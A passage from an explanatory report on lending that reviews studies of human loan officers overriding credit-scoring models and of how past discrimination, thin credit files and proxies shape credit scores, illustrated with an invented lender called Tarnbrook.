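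The comparison depends on two assumptions that lenders should check. First, the lenient officer must approve everyone the strict one would, plus some more. If she favours applicants with family support and he favours people from his home town, the difference between their approvals is not a set of extra loans. Second, the officers must affect repayment only by approving or refusing, and not by setting different terms or giving different advice. Even if both assumptions hold, the comparison can't show whether either officer makes better decisions than the score, or anything about applicants whom every officer refuses. It also needs a lot of data. Tarnbrook would need about 20,000 files per officer to distinguish a 14 percent default rate on the extra loans from the break-even 10 percent.

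### A lender that brought its officers back

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared officers' decisions with a model's terms at a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small-business owners. Officers decided alone from 2016 to 2020, and a model decided alone from 2021 to the middle of 2023. Since then the model has recommended and officers have decided. The company brought officers back partly because regulators capped its interest rate at 24 percent, so the model could no longer cover a high risk by charging more. Competition was also pushing the company towards customers it expected to be harder to judge from data.

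The model uses more than 20,000 variables. It recommends approval or refusal, and in either case suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term. A computer assigns the file at random to an officer, who meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who prepared the application. The officer can change any part of the recommendation, including a refusal, and must write down why.

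The economists studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended refusing 61 percent of them. The officers also offered more generous terms than the model. Their average credit line was about 162,000 yuan, against the model's 127,000. They charged 14.5 percent interest instead of 18.2, and allowed 25 months instead of 17.

The officers' terms earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan under the model's terms. As a share of the amount each customer borrowed, the average gain was only 0.2 percent, and the median gain was about the same. The results varied widely from loan to loan. Chen and colleagues found that officers increased the profit on 57 percent of loans and reduced it on the other 43 percent.

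In the economists' own worked example, the model recommended a credit line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8 percent, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8 percent. The customer borrowed 100,000 and repaid it within the year, for a profit of 5,933 yuan. Because the model's limit was half as large, the economists assumed that she would have borrowed half as much under it, for a profit of 3,491 yuan. They therefore attributed a gain of 2,442 yuan to the officer. But each 100 yuan lent earned about 5.9 yuan on the officer's terms and 7.0 on the model's, so the officer did better only by lending more. Across the whole sample, too, profit rose by 9 percent, but credit lines were 27 percent larger. If the company could have lent the extra money to other customers at the model's margin, the officers' advantage could disappear.

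For the 61 percent of loans that the model would have refused, the economists also had to assume that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate, and that this person would have repaid just as the actual borrower did.

Liu, in his discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, objects most strongly to the assumption that a customer is equally likely to default on either set of terms. If that were true, the model's recommendations would carry no information about default, though predicting default is a large part of its job. The assumption also hides an officer's most serious mistakes, where the larger loan causes the default. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis using only loans that never fell ten days behind and got similar results. The check shows that defaults don't drive their findings, but it excludes the loans Liu is concerned about.

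This company also nearly always recovers the principal, for reasons that may not apply elsewhere. China has no personal bankruptcy, and the company's debt collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates. The study therefore mainly measures how much interest the officers brought in, rather than how many bad loans they avoided. Avoiding bad loans matters more at Tarnbrook, where one default wipes out the profit on nine good loans.

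The applications that officers refused are missing because Chinese privacy rules do not allow the company to keep them. Chen and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their results. Officers rarely refuse someone the model has approved, they say, so the missing cases are those in which officer and model agreed. Liu would like to know how many approved applicants the officers refused. He would worry little if it was fewer than 5 percent, but at 20 or 30 percent he would want much stronger caveats. Because of the missing applications, the 61 percent is only the share of borrowers whom the model had refused, not the rate at which officers overrode its refusals. Nobody outside the company knows how often officers accepted a refusal.

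### What made the officers' changes better or worse

The average matters less to a lender than how results vary from loan to loan. Chen and colleagues used officers' written comments, personnel records and time stamps to find out when officers made or lost money compared with the model. For each feature, the table shows how much more or less officers contributed to profit on loans with that feature than on loans without it, in yuan per 100,000 borrowed. The table also splits the year at 1 July 2024, when the company changed how it paid officers.

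| Feature of the loan | Whole of 2024 | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | +460 | +204 | +787 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +440 | +404 | +483 |
| Officer discussed the prospects of the business | +215 | +22 | +466 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | −998 | −1,569 | −306 |
| Officer was behind colleagues on approvals that day | −700 | −597 | −937 |
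| Employee who prepared the file worked in a remote region | −596 | −884 | −203 |
| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1,465 | −1,324 | −1,718 |
| Officer decided during the busiest hours of the day | −233 | −1 | −603 |

The positive rows all involve soft information. One officer noted that a borrower's debts had risen because he had renovated his home and that the work was now finished, which is the same kind of fact as the bakery's payroll letter. Referred customers also brought a small gain of 219 yuan.

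The evidence that personal ties do harm is firmer than the evidence that soft information helps. Because the computer assigned files at random, chance determined whether an officer came from the borrower's province. But an officer who has decided to approve a loan has a reason to write good news in the comments, and the files of applicants with bad news are missing. Liu therefore suspects that the gains from soft information partly reflect which loans got into the sample. When the economists assumed that customers would have borrowed the same amount on the model's terms, up to its limit, the losses from ties, targets and remote files remained significant, but only two of the five signs of soft information did. Much of the gain from soft information therefore came from larger loans.

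Targets made officers' decisions worse. To create peer pressure, the company showed each officer's approvals in real time on a large screen in the meeting room. Officers who were behind the usual pace made worse changes to the model's terms.

Fatigue had a smaller effect. Officers did worse between 10 and 11 a.m. and between 4 and 5 p.m., when approvals peaked. They also did worse around public holidays, by 385 yuan. These measures are indirect, since nobody tested how tired the officers were, and the files may also differ during busy hours.

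Chen and colleagues interpret the large loss on borrowers with other debts as a sign of algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a model's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Such cases are complicated, the officers' screens flag them, and the model is better at complicated records. One officer told the economists that "we have better judgement than the model". But the measure shows only that the borrower had other loans, so the result would be the same if officers trusted the model but misjudged the debts. Asking applicants for documents that the model had already processed is a more direct sign of aversion. It was associated with a loss of 481 yuan, but the association was no longer significant once the economists controlled for the other features.

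The July change made repayment count for half of an officer's evaluation, alongside the number of loans approved. Afterwards soft information was worth more, and the losses from home-province ties and remote files shrank and were no longer statistically significant. But the losses from falling behind colleagues and working through busy hours grew. These changes can't all be attributed to the pay rule, because the company separated its lending department from its sales department at about the same time and had no comparison group on the old pay scheme. In any case, these features explain little of the overall variation, as each of the economists' regressions accounted for between 1 and 2.4 percent of it.

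### Giving lenders more room to disagree

The Chinese study does not show whether officers caused the gains. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) randomly chose which lenders could depart from a model's advice. The lenders were 428 firms that offer trade credit, meaning they sell goods to other businesses and let them pay later. The firms subscribed to an online platform that scored their customers and recommended a credit limit for each one. At the end of November 2018, half of the firms got a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit, with instructions to use it if they had private information about the customer. None of the firms knew they were in an experiment.

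The firms with the slider moved 18 percent further from the recommended limits than the other firms did. They shifted credit from some customers to others without lending more overall. Over the next three months, their customers paid better and had better credit scores than the other firms' customers.

That improvement in credit risk came entirely from customers that were private firms with neither public accounts nor social media pages. For public companies, and for private ones with some online presence, the extra discretion made no detectable difference. The model could use those customers' data as well as any person could. When several suppliers were competing for a customer, those with the slider ended up with worse credit risk but more orders. They may have accepted the risk on purpose, since a supplier wants sales as well as prompt payment and the model predicts only late payment.

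The random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than the Chinese comparison. But it compares more discretion with less, because firms in the other half could still depart somewhat from the recommended limits. Three months is also a short time for judging credit, and the model, now eight years old, used less information than current ones. One of the three economists sits on the platform's advisory board. Still, the pattern fits Liu's finding, from officers telephoning borrowers with odd accounts, that people help when they can learn something the data lack.

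### Whether reviewers stop a model that discriminates

Lenders and lawmakers also expect a human reviewer to catch unfair recommendations, and a test of profit does not measure whether the reviewer does. In the summer of 2023, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested that expectation with 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, about half from banking and half from human resources. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the design in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

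First, 528 members of the public played applicants. In the lending half of the study, a trust game, each received 100 tokens, worth €4.30, which then grew to 300. They could send any amount back to the lender, and returned 108 on average. The researchers then trained models to predict who would send back the most. One version used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The other left both out.

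The bankers then made 12 choices, each between two applicants, knowing each one's age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score. Their pay depended on how much one of the people they chose had returned. A third of them got no advice, a third got advice from the fairer model and a third from the discriminatory one. The researchers told those with a model which kind it was, and warned those with the discriminatory model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The human-resources staff did the same with job applicants whose task was adding up numbers.

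The warning made no difference. The professionals followed discriminatory advice just as often as fair advice. Without a model, they slightly favoured women. With the fairer model that preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory one it turned into a preference for men. The discriminatory model also led them to choose fewer Italians. The human reviewers therefore passed the model's bias on to the outcome. The fairer model did not reduce bias by nationality, because the professionals' own preferences still influenced their choices.

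Reviewers generally relied little on the models. Even when a model graded one applicant much higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, whichever model they had. This is closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's advice without checking it. Yet even this weak influence changed which group was at a disadvantage, so a model's bias can affect decisions even when reviewers often ignore its advice.

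The experiment was very different from the work of a loan office. The bankers chose between two people, while a loan officer judges one applicant against a standard. Sending back tokens measures generosity more than the ability to repay a debt over three years. The professionals had the same six facts as the model and nobody to telephone, so they lacked the extra information that might be a reviewer's main advantage. Only a few euros were at stake, and nobody would audit their choices. An officer with documents, a supervisor and a legal duty not to discriminate may do better, but the study provides no evidence of this. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer rules about when to override.

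Pay may influence how hard reviewers look for bias. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender, with a model's predictions of default available to them. When an explanation showed that the model marked down women or people who weren't white, participants were more likely to override it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations, though less so when the explanations were about money alone. A lender that pays reviewers for repayment, as the Chinese company began to do, therefore can't rely on them to ask for information that would reveal discrimination.

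*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) uses confidential records of American mortgage applications. The records include the recommendation of an automated system that does not use race, so the human lender's decision can be compared with it. Minority applicants had lower credit scores and more debt on average, and the automated systems approved them less often. These and other recorded facts explained most of the difference in refusal rates, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained.

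That remaining gap could come partly from prejudice and partly from facts that lenders saw but the economists did not. The automated recommendations help separate the two. If a system that does not use race still treats two applicants differently when they look identical in the economists' data, some other fact must account for it. Bhutta and colleagues found that such facts explained at least some of the gap. They concluded that unequal treatment by lenders has played a smaller part in recent years than earlier research suggested.

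This result is reassuring about the average mortgage lender, which works from detailed written guidelines. But it would not reveal a single branch that helps some applicants more than others, and reviewers of personal loans often have more freedom. The benchmark is also limited because a system that does not use race can still rely on facts shaped by past discrimination.

### Getting reviewers to disagree at the right moments

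A reviewer adds nothing if she always agrees with the score, and does harm if she overrides it at random. Neither problem is specific to lending. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them background information about the patient did. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that a better model can make the combined result worse, because people who expect the machine to be right have less reason to pay attention.

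One way to improve the use of advice is to make it simpler. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan specialists to judge simplified versions of real applications whose outcomes were already known, and paid them ten cents for every correct decision. Some specialists saw no AI advice, some saw the model's exact risk score, and the rest saw only whether the score was above a threshold of 30, 50 or 70 percent, depending on their group.

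The specialists who saw only whether an applicant's chance of repayment was above or below 50 percent made the most accurate decisions. They were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score and 6 points more accurate than those without AI, and they worked about 7 percent faster than the group with the exact score. Less information may have helped because an exact score can lead a cautious specialist to refuse an applicant she should approve. If the model puts the chance of repayment at 55 percent, the right decision under these rules is to approve, but she may refuse. If she sees only "above 50 percent", she can't distinguish this applicant from one at 90 percent, and she approves both.

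The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. In the experiment, a wrong approval and a wrong refusal counted equally, so the right threshold was 50 percent. At Tarnbrook, a default costs far more than a lost customer, and the equivalent threshold is the existing cut-off of 565.

However, the specialists in this experiment had no information beyond what the model used. An officer who has just learned about the bakery's payroll needs to know how far below the cut-off the applicant scored, because an explained late payment may justify approving an applicant who scored 560 but not one who scored 500. Simple signals work best where review means rereading the same file, and a lender in that position should ask whether it needs a reviewer.

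When reviewers have something to add, seeing the model's reasons seems to help. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. They varied whether the human evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether they saw the reasons behind the algorithm's recommendation. People and algorithm together made better decisions than either alone, though the size of the gain differed across the four combinations.

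Lu explained in an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already very accurate and the gains came from a small number of corrections. Evaluators were not told to disagree with the algorithm. Seeing its reasons did not make them disagree much more often, but helped them choose the right cases. They did best when the reasons seemed to contradict the recommendation. At Tarnbrook, for example, the model might recommend refusal when nearly all the facts it relied on look favourable. Evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse. According to Lu, the corrections mostly kept good borrowers from being refused, without a significant increase in bad loans.

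A related field experiment at a large Asian microloan company suggests that explanations alone are not enough. *1 + 1 > 2?* reports that evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had only a large amount of information about the applicant or only an explanation from the machine. Evaluators with both had significantly fewer defaults than the machine by itself. An explanation shows a reviewer where the model may have gone wrong, but she needs other facts to find out whether it did.

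### Designing the reviewer's job

These studies suggest that human review helps in a fairly narrow set of cases, when the reviewer can learn something relevant that the model doesn't have, has a reason to care whether the loan is repaid, and has the time to find out. She is more likely to learn something new about applicants with thin files or irregular incomes than about those with long, ordinary records. Tarnbrook's referral band selects applicants only by how close they are to the cut-off. The lender could also refer people below the band whose files are short or contain one isolated period of trouble.

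One goodwill approval at a score of 555 loses Tarnbrook as much, on average, as 17 reviews cost. The lender should therefore worry less about how long reviews take than about officers' reasons for changing decisions.

A lender can let officers supply facts and let the scorecard combine them, which keeps the benefit of soft information and limits the damage from officers weighing it badly. When the officer confirms that the bakery paid its staff late, she enters the correction, and the software recalculates the score without the two late payments. The score rises from 560 to 604, which is high enough for approval. She doesn't have to decide how much weight to give a payroll letter. Tarnbrook would have to check later that people with excused late payments repay as well as people who never paid late, since some excuses will be weaker than others.

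The Chinese results suggest several changes that cost almost nothing. Only 5 percent of the loans there involved an officer and a borrower from the same province, so a computer could easily send those files to another officer. Tarnbrook could do the same whenever an officer knows the applicant. It could also leave out the live scoreboard and spread files evenly over the day. If it pays officers according to how their loans perform, it should limit how many files each one handles, because the losses from pressure and busy hours grew after the Chinese company started paying this way. It should also tell officers how their decisions turned out. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never found out whether they or the AI had been right.

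Human reviewers are still not a safeguard against a biased model. The professionals in that study followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice, even after a warning, so the lender has to find and remove the bias before reviewers see the recommendation. It also has to check the final decisions separately, because a reviewer can introduce a difference between groups that the model didn't have.

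For Tarnbrook, the coin toss within the referral band is the best test, even though it takes years to give a clear answer about profit. In the meantime, the lender can look for large problems that show up sooner, such as an officer whose approved borrowers miss their first payments twice as often as her colleagues' do. It can also give officers old files with known outcomes, as Dreyfuss and Hoong did, with the model's advice on only some of them. This test takes a few afternoons and measures how well officers read a file and use a score. It can't measure what they would have learned by telephone, and the old files cover only applicants who got a loan.

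## Tracing past discrimination through the data into the score

A lender can't rely on its reviewers to remove a bias from the score, so its analysts have to look for one in the data. They will meet two complaints that people often confuse. One is that members of a group repay more often than their scores predict. The other is that the scores predict their repayment correctly, but past discrimination helped to create the risk. Correcting an inaccurate score earns the lender money, because it stops turning away good customers. The lender loses no money by using an accurate score, even though that score can carry old unfairness into new decisions.

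Analysts can use repayment records to check whether a score misjudges a group. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black borrowers all scored 590 on Tarnbrook's card, which predicts 45 defaults in each group (all Tarnbrook's figures are invented). If 45 white borrowers default but only 25 Black borrowers do, the card is too harsh on Black applicants. If 45 default in each group, the card is accurate at that score, but the comparison doesn't explain why those people defaulted. To show that discrimination created some of the risk, analysts need to know whether the same people would have repaid more often with a cheaper loan, a higher credit limit or a different start in life. A lender's files record only what happened, so that evidence has to come from experiments or from chance events that resemble them.

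### Repayment at the same score

The best American evidence on misjudgement shows the opposite of what many critics of scoring expect. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit bureau records to census answers and tax returns for more than 25 million people. They used VantageScore 4.0, a FICO competitor that predicts whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on any account within two years. In 2020 the average score was 719 for white people and 621 for Black people. It was 740 for people with parents in the top fifth by income and 630 for those with parents in the bottom fifth.

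They then compared people with the same score. Among those at 650, 61 percent of Black people fell 90 days behind on a debt over the next four years, compared with 47 percent of white people and 39 percent of Asian people. The rate was 54 percent for people whose parents were in the bottom fifth by income and 43 percent for those whose parents were in the top fifth. So on average, the score understated the risk that Black people and people from poor families would fall behind. The racial gap was widest among people in their early to mid twenties, who had little credit history. It narrowed by age 30 but never closed.

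The company behind VantageScore reported no such gap in 2022, but it had guessed people's race from their ZIP codes. Bakker and colleagues repeated its calculation and found that the guessing was the main reason for the different result. Most ZIP codes contain people of several races, so comparing ZIP codes makes the differences between individuals of different races look smaller.

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) found a similar error in loan prices. They examined about 80,000 personal loans from a large American fintech platform, whose model used neither race nor gender. Loans to men and to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other groups, which they traced to miscalibration. The model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women, so Black borrowers and men got relatively favourable prices.

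A gap in default rates between groups at the same score does not prove that the score is biased towards one group, because imprecision alone can produce it. Suppose Tarnbrook has two groups of 1,000 applicants. Each group contains safe applicants, 4 percent of whom default, and risky applicants, 16 percent of whom default. In both groups, the score puts 80 percent of each kind in the right band.

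| Applicants in the high band (invented) | Group with 700 safe people | Group with 400 safe people |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people, correctly placed | 560 | 320 |
| Shaky people, wrongly placed | 60 | 120 |
| Defaults expected | 32 | 32 |
| Default rate | 5.2% | 7.3% |

The score makes the same mistakes in both groups, yet people with high scores default more often in the group with fewer safe borrowers. Blattner and Nelson (2021) made this point with simulations in *How Costly is Noise?*, after finding that default rates at the same score differed between groups of American mortgage applicants. This weakens the conclusion that scores favour disadvantaged groups, but it doesn't support the claim that scores are systematically too harsh on them.

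Good payers from low-scoring groups still have reason to complain. Bakker and colleagues also compared people whose later repayment was the same, and the Black people among them had started with lower scores. A score can be too generous to a group on average and still rank many of its reliable members too low, because facts they share with group members who repaid poorly lower their scores.

### Unequal credit limits

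Past treatment can affect a score through something as ordinary as a credit limit. Suppose two Tarnbrook applicants each owe $900 on a credit card. One has a limit of $3,000 and uses 30 percent of it. The other uses 90 percent of her limit, which is only $1,000 because years ago a card company gave smaller limits to people from her neighbourhood. The two applicants have the same debt and have behaved the same way.

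Tarnbrook's current scorecard gives everyone who uses more than 70 percent of their limits 23 points fewer than people who use 30 to 70 percent. Suppose the analysts split the top range because people close to their limits default more than the rest, and the gap between these two applicants grows to 35 points. If the first applicant scores 590, her estimated default risk is 4.5 percent and the system approves her. The second then scores 555, with an estimated risk of 13.7 percent, and the system recommends refusal.

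The example assumes that the two women are equally risky. If they are, the score overstates the second woman's risk, and Tarnbrook loses an expected profit of about $330 by refusing her a $6,000 loan. But she may really be more likely to miss a payment, because with only $100 of unused credit she has less to fall back on when the car breaks down. In that case the score is at least partly right, and the old limit helped create the risk that the score measures. Either complaint could follow from the same history, depending on how much the limit affects her repayment.

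Tarnbrook can't settle this by comparing borrowers with high and low limits, because card companies usually give low limits to people they already consider risky. It would need cases where limits differed for reasons unrelated to risk, for example because a card company raised them for randomly chosen customers.

Bakker and colleagues found that groups with lower scores used more of their card limits and applied for credit more often, yet owed less, which suggests that they had tighter limits. To break down the score gap between Black and white people, they reweighted the Black people in their data to match the white people on one set of characteristics after another. Histories as an authorized user, someone a parent or partner adds to a card, accounted for 12 percent of the gap. Black and Hispanic children were half as likely as white children to have such an account, so parents with good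 credit passed on an advantage. The age and type of a person's first account added almost nothing. Late payments accounted for another 65 percent.

Unequal starting terms therefore seem to matter less than unequal payment records, at least among young adults. However, the decomposition treats late payments as a separate cause, and a low credit limit or an expensive loan might have caused some of them.

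### Default records that the lender helped to write

One way a lender influences whether its borrowers default is through the interest rate it charges. Suppose Tarnbrook once charged some customers 20 percent interest and other, equally risky customers 10 percent. On $6,000 over three years, the monthly payment is $223 at the higher rate and $194 at the lower. If the extra $29 pushed the default rate from 5 percent to 7 percent, the next scorecard would predict a 7 percent default rate for similar customers. The prediction would be right as long as Tarnbrook kept charging them 20 percent.

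American mortgage borrowers have paid unequal prices, but the measured differences are small. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) compared borrowers whose credit risk was equivalent under the pricing rules of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Lenders charged Latino and African-American borrowers 0.079 percentage points more on loans to buy a home and 0.036 points more on refinancing, which cost them $765 million a year in total. On a $200,000 loan, the larger difference adds roughly $160 to the first year's interest, which is unlikely to cause many defaults. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, which uses newer data, puts the difference in cost at nearly zero. Neither result covers payday loans or the car loans that some dealers mark up, where rates can vary far more.

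The way a lender collects debts also affects the repayment record. Suppose two borrowers each miss two payments. If Tarnbrook telephones one and agrees a new schedule, but sends the other's debt to an agency, only the second may reach 90 days overdue and count as a default. The underwriters in the earlier example telephoned white applicants twice as often as Black ones, and collectors with the same habit would leave similar gaps in the repayment data. The effect can also go the other way. Blattner and Nelson cite research which found that lenders let borrowers suspend payments more often in areas with more minority residents and among people with low incomes. Such leniency would make those groups' records look better.

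Bakker and colleagues doubt that unequal loan terms explain much, and their strongest evidence is the kinds of debt young people fall behind on. By age 30, 73 percent of Black people had been 90 days late on something in the previous four years, compared with 36 percent of white people. Most of these debts were not loans. Unpaid phone, television, gas and electricity bills were the most common, with an average balance of about $984 among people who owed anything, followed by medical bills. Phone and utility companies offer much the same terms to everyone, so more expensive contracts can't be the main reason that one group pays late more often.

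### What lies behind the early defaults

Discrimination in jobs and pay could still have caused the late payments by leaving people with less money. Bakker and colleagues tested how much of the racial gap in late payment income could explain. In their data, people one percentage point higher in the income ranking during their twenties were 0.35 points less likely to fall 90 days behind. Black and white people differed by about 16 points in income rank, which would produce a gap of about 5.5 points (16 × 0.35). The actual gap was 37 points, so income accounts for roughly 15 percent of it. Allowing for unstable incomes raised the figure to at most 19 percent, and adding wealth raised it to a third. Large gaps remained even among people who earned more than $300,000 every year.

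These calculations use ordinary correlations, so the economists had to assume that people with more money also tend to have other advantages that help them repay. If that assumption holds, a third is an upper limit. Income and wealth measured at one moment also leave out much of the history. Parents' credit scores alone accounted for about a third of the gaps.

The most persuasive part of the study follows children who moved. It compares people who moved to similar places at different ages in childhood, so that some spent more of their childhood there. Each extra year in a place where people were one percentage point less likely to fall behind lowered the child's own chance of falling behind as an adult by 0.02 points. Childhood exposure explained at least half of the differences between hometowns, and the child's adult income accounted for at most a tenth of that effect. Comparisons between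 siblings gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the effect arose because careful families chose better places.

The racial gap in repayment can depend on where people grew up. White people who grew up in Norfolk County, Massachusetts, and DuPage County, Illinois, repaid at similar rates, but Black people from Norfolk were 32 points more likely to repay than those from DuPage. The economists consider the evidence on race only suggestive, because the study of people who moved measures differences between places better than differences between groups.

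Redlining and restrictive deeds influenced where Black families could live, and Bakker and colleagues find that where children live affects how they later repay. Past housing policy could therefore plausibly affect present scores, but they didn't measure its effect on where families lived. They also hypothesize that the 1874 failure of the Freedman's Savings Bank, which served formerly enslaved people, may have affected families' dealings with lenders for generations.

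A scorecard can predict accurately and still do harm. Late phone bills do predict late loan payments, and a lender that ignored them would lose money. But if where applicants grew up contributed to their late bills, their scores are lower partly because of something they did not choose, and being refused a loan makes it harder for them to build a better record.

### Thin files and noisy scores

Some people have no bad record but too little credit history. Such a thin file makes a score less precise, and an imprecise score can harm people even when it gets their average risk right. Suppose 1,000 Tarnbrook applicants have thin files. Half have a 5 percent chance of default and half have a 17 percent chance, but their files look alike. The best forecast for each of them is 11 percent, which is over Tarnbrook's limit of 10, so the system refuses them all. If it approved them, 11 percent would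 default, as forecast. With longer files, the system could have identified the 500 lower-risk applicants, and Tarnbrook would have earned about $150,000 by lending to them.

Imprecision also helps some people. If the two halves had risks of 3 and 13 percent, the average would be 8 percent and everybody would get a loan, including 500 people who lose the lender money. Imprecision harms groups whose average risk is above the cut-off, and these groups often have thin files.

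Blattner and Nelson used TransUnion records on 50 million people from 2009 to 2017 to test how well VantageScore 3.0 predicted default among mortgage applicants, including those who were refused. They counted refused applicants as defaulting if they fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line within two years of applying. Nearly all refused applicants had at least one such account, and among approved applicants, defaults on these accounts were a good guide to mortgage defaults. The score's AUC was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

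They then asked whether the formula or the data was at fault. The formula might be less accurate for minority borrowers because the law forbids using race, so one set of weights has to serve everybody, or because there are too few minority borrowers to influence the fitting. If so, refitting should help. They built their own models from 219 facts in the credit files of 364,979 applicants, first for everybody together and then separately for each group. They also tried giving each group equal weight. The gap in accuracy hardly changed with either logistic regression or boosted trees. The separate models used much the same facts in much the same way, which suggests that a missed payment means about the same thing in every group.

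Differences in the make-up of credit files were a better explanation for the gap in accuracy, accounting for 46 to 53 percent of it. The AUC was 0.72 for people with only one or two accounts, compared with 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Scores were also less accurate for people with a serious past default. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts and about twice as likely to have a serious default.

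The remaining half came mostly from people with clean records, so the hard part was predicting a first default. Blattner and Nelson suspected that some borrowers had defaulted earlier on payday loans, which the main bureaus don't record, but adding payday records made no difference. They think it more likely that minority and low-income workers face more sudden losses of income, which lenders can't predict from a credit file. Stanford Graduate School of Business quotes Blattner as saying, "We're working with data that's flawed for all sorts of historical reasons."

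To estimate the benefit of better data, the two economists built a model of a mortgage lender. They needed to know how well applicants near the cutoff for approval repay their loans. For this they used the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that makes regulators examine whether banks lend throughout their local areas. Banks approve more loans just before an examination, and the economists could see how the extra borrowers repaid. In the model, the random error in minority applicants' scores was 2.2 times as large as in others'. Making the scores equally precise would cut the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people who should not have been refused.

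That last estimate depends on assumptions about the shape of the errors, and the study had to infer race from names and addresses. Bakker and colleagues also found that 94 percent of Black people had a credit file by 30, slightly more than the population as a whole, and that they had an average of 10 accounts, compared with 11 for white people. A larger minority of Black people could still have only one or two accounts, and mortgage applicants differ from everyone else. But if most people's files are about equally thick, thin files can't explain most of the difference in average scores, and they are a better explanation of why lenders refuse reliable people.

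Studies disagree about whether modelling can help. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a widely used score with a machine-learning model and found that the score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores. Their model predicted better for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor data better, and these groups moved up in the ranking. Blattner and Nelson's own models did no better than VantageScore. The two studies also address different questions, since a new model can improve accuracy for everybody without changing the gap between groups. A lender can check which case applies by running both models on its own thin files.

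More complex models create another problem for these applicants. Kanziga and colleagues, whose hybrid adds a correction from boosted trees to an ordinary scorecard, checked who received forecasts that depended heavily on the correction. In their East African survey data, such forecasts were 18 percentage points more common among rural people than among urban people, and 32 points more common among people with only primary schooling than among those with more. Men and women hardly differed. The survey did not cover loan repayment, so this is weak evidence about credit, but people with the least on record probably get the forecasts that are hardest to explain or dispute.

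Refusing credit also keeps thin files thin. An applicant whom Tarnbrook refuses makes no payments that a bureau could record, so her next application starts from the same short file. Blattner and Nelson call this credit score hysteresis, borrowing economists' word for unemployment that persists after its original cause has gone.

### What remains after removing race

Taking race off the scorecard doesn't remove the information that other fields carry about it. Suppose that in Tarnbrook's old records 5 percent of white borrowers and 10 percent of Black borrowers defaulted, and that neighbourhood made no difference within either group. A district where 80 percent of borrowers are Black will then have a default rate of 9 percent, and one where 20 percent are Black will have a rate of 6 percent. If analysts drop race from the data but keep district, district will predict default in the regression,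 and an applicant from the first district will score about 13 points lower than one from the second.

District has become a proxy, a permitted field that carries information about membership of a protected group. White people in the first district lose 13 points because of who their neighbours are, and Black people in the second gain points for the same reason. The analysts can detect this by fitting a test version of the model that includes race. The 13 points then fall to zero, because district adds no information of its own. If most of the points had remained, district would have been measuring something real about the applicant or the place.

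Ordinary credit files seem to contain few strong proxies for race or ethnicity. Blattner and Nelson cite earlier research which found that the information in typical credit scores was not a proxy for either. Their own boosted trees predicted minority status from a credit file better than logistic regression did, but the accuracy gap was about the same with either method. Addresses, shopping habits and the names of payees in a bank account are much more revealing, so a lender that adds such data has to test for proxies again.

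Flexible models might reconstruct race from fields that look harmless individually. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) examines whether this matters. The economists predicted default on American mortgages with traditional methods and with machine learning, then checked whose estimated risk fell under the newer model. It fell for about 65 percent of white and Asian borrowers and about 50 percent of Black and Hispanic borrowers, according to their plain-language summary. They separated two possible causes of this difference. The model might have reconstructed race from other fields (triangulation), or it might have captured real patterns in risk that a simpler formula had smoothed over (flexibility). Flexibility accounted for most of the difference.

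If a new model widens the gap between groups because it infers race from other data, a lender's analysts can look for the offending field and remove it. But if the gap widens because the model predicts default better, there is no such field to remove. Some people whose risk the old formula underestimated now get worse terms, and Tarnbrook has to decide openly whether the extra accuracy is worth that.

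Excluding race from a credit score can also narrow the gap between Black and white people's scores. Bakker and colleagues calculated that Black people would score about 130 points below white people on average, instead of about 100, if the score used the predictive information in race. So the rule against using race prevents unequal treatment and also spares many Black borrowers a lower score based on how others have repaid.

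### Old decisions as the target

Training a model to copy people's past lending decisions is the most direct way to preserve past discrimination. Analysts may be tempted to do this because decisions are plentiful and available immediately, while defaults are rare and take two years to appear. Countrywide derived its 1993 mortgage rules by watching expert underwriters, so the rules captured the underwriters' skill and any prejudices they had.

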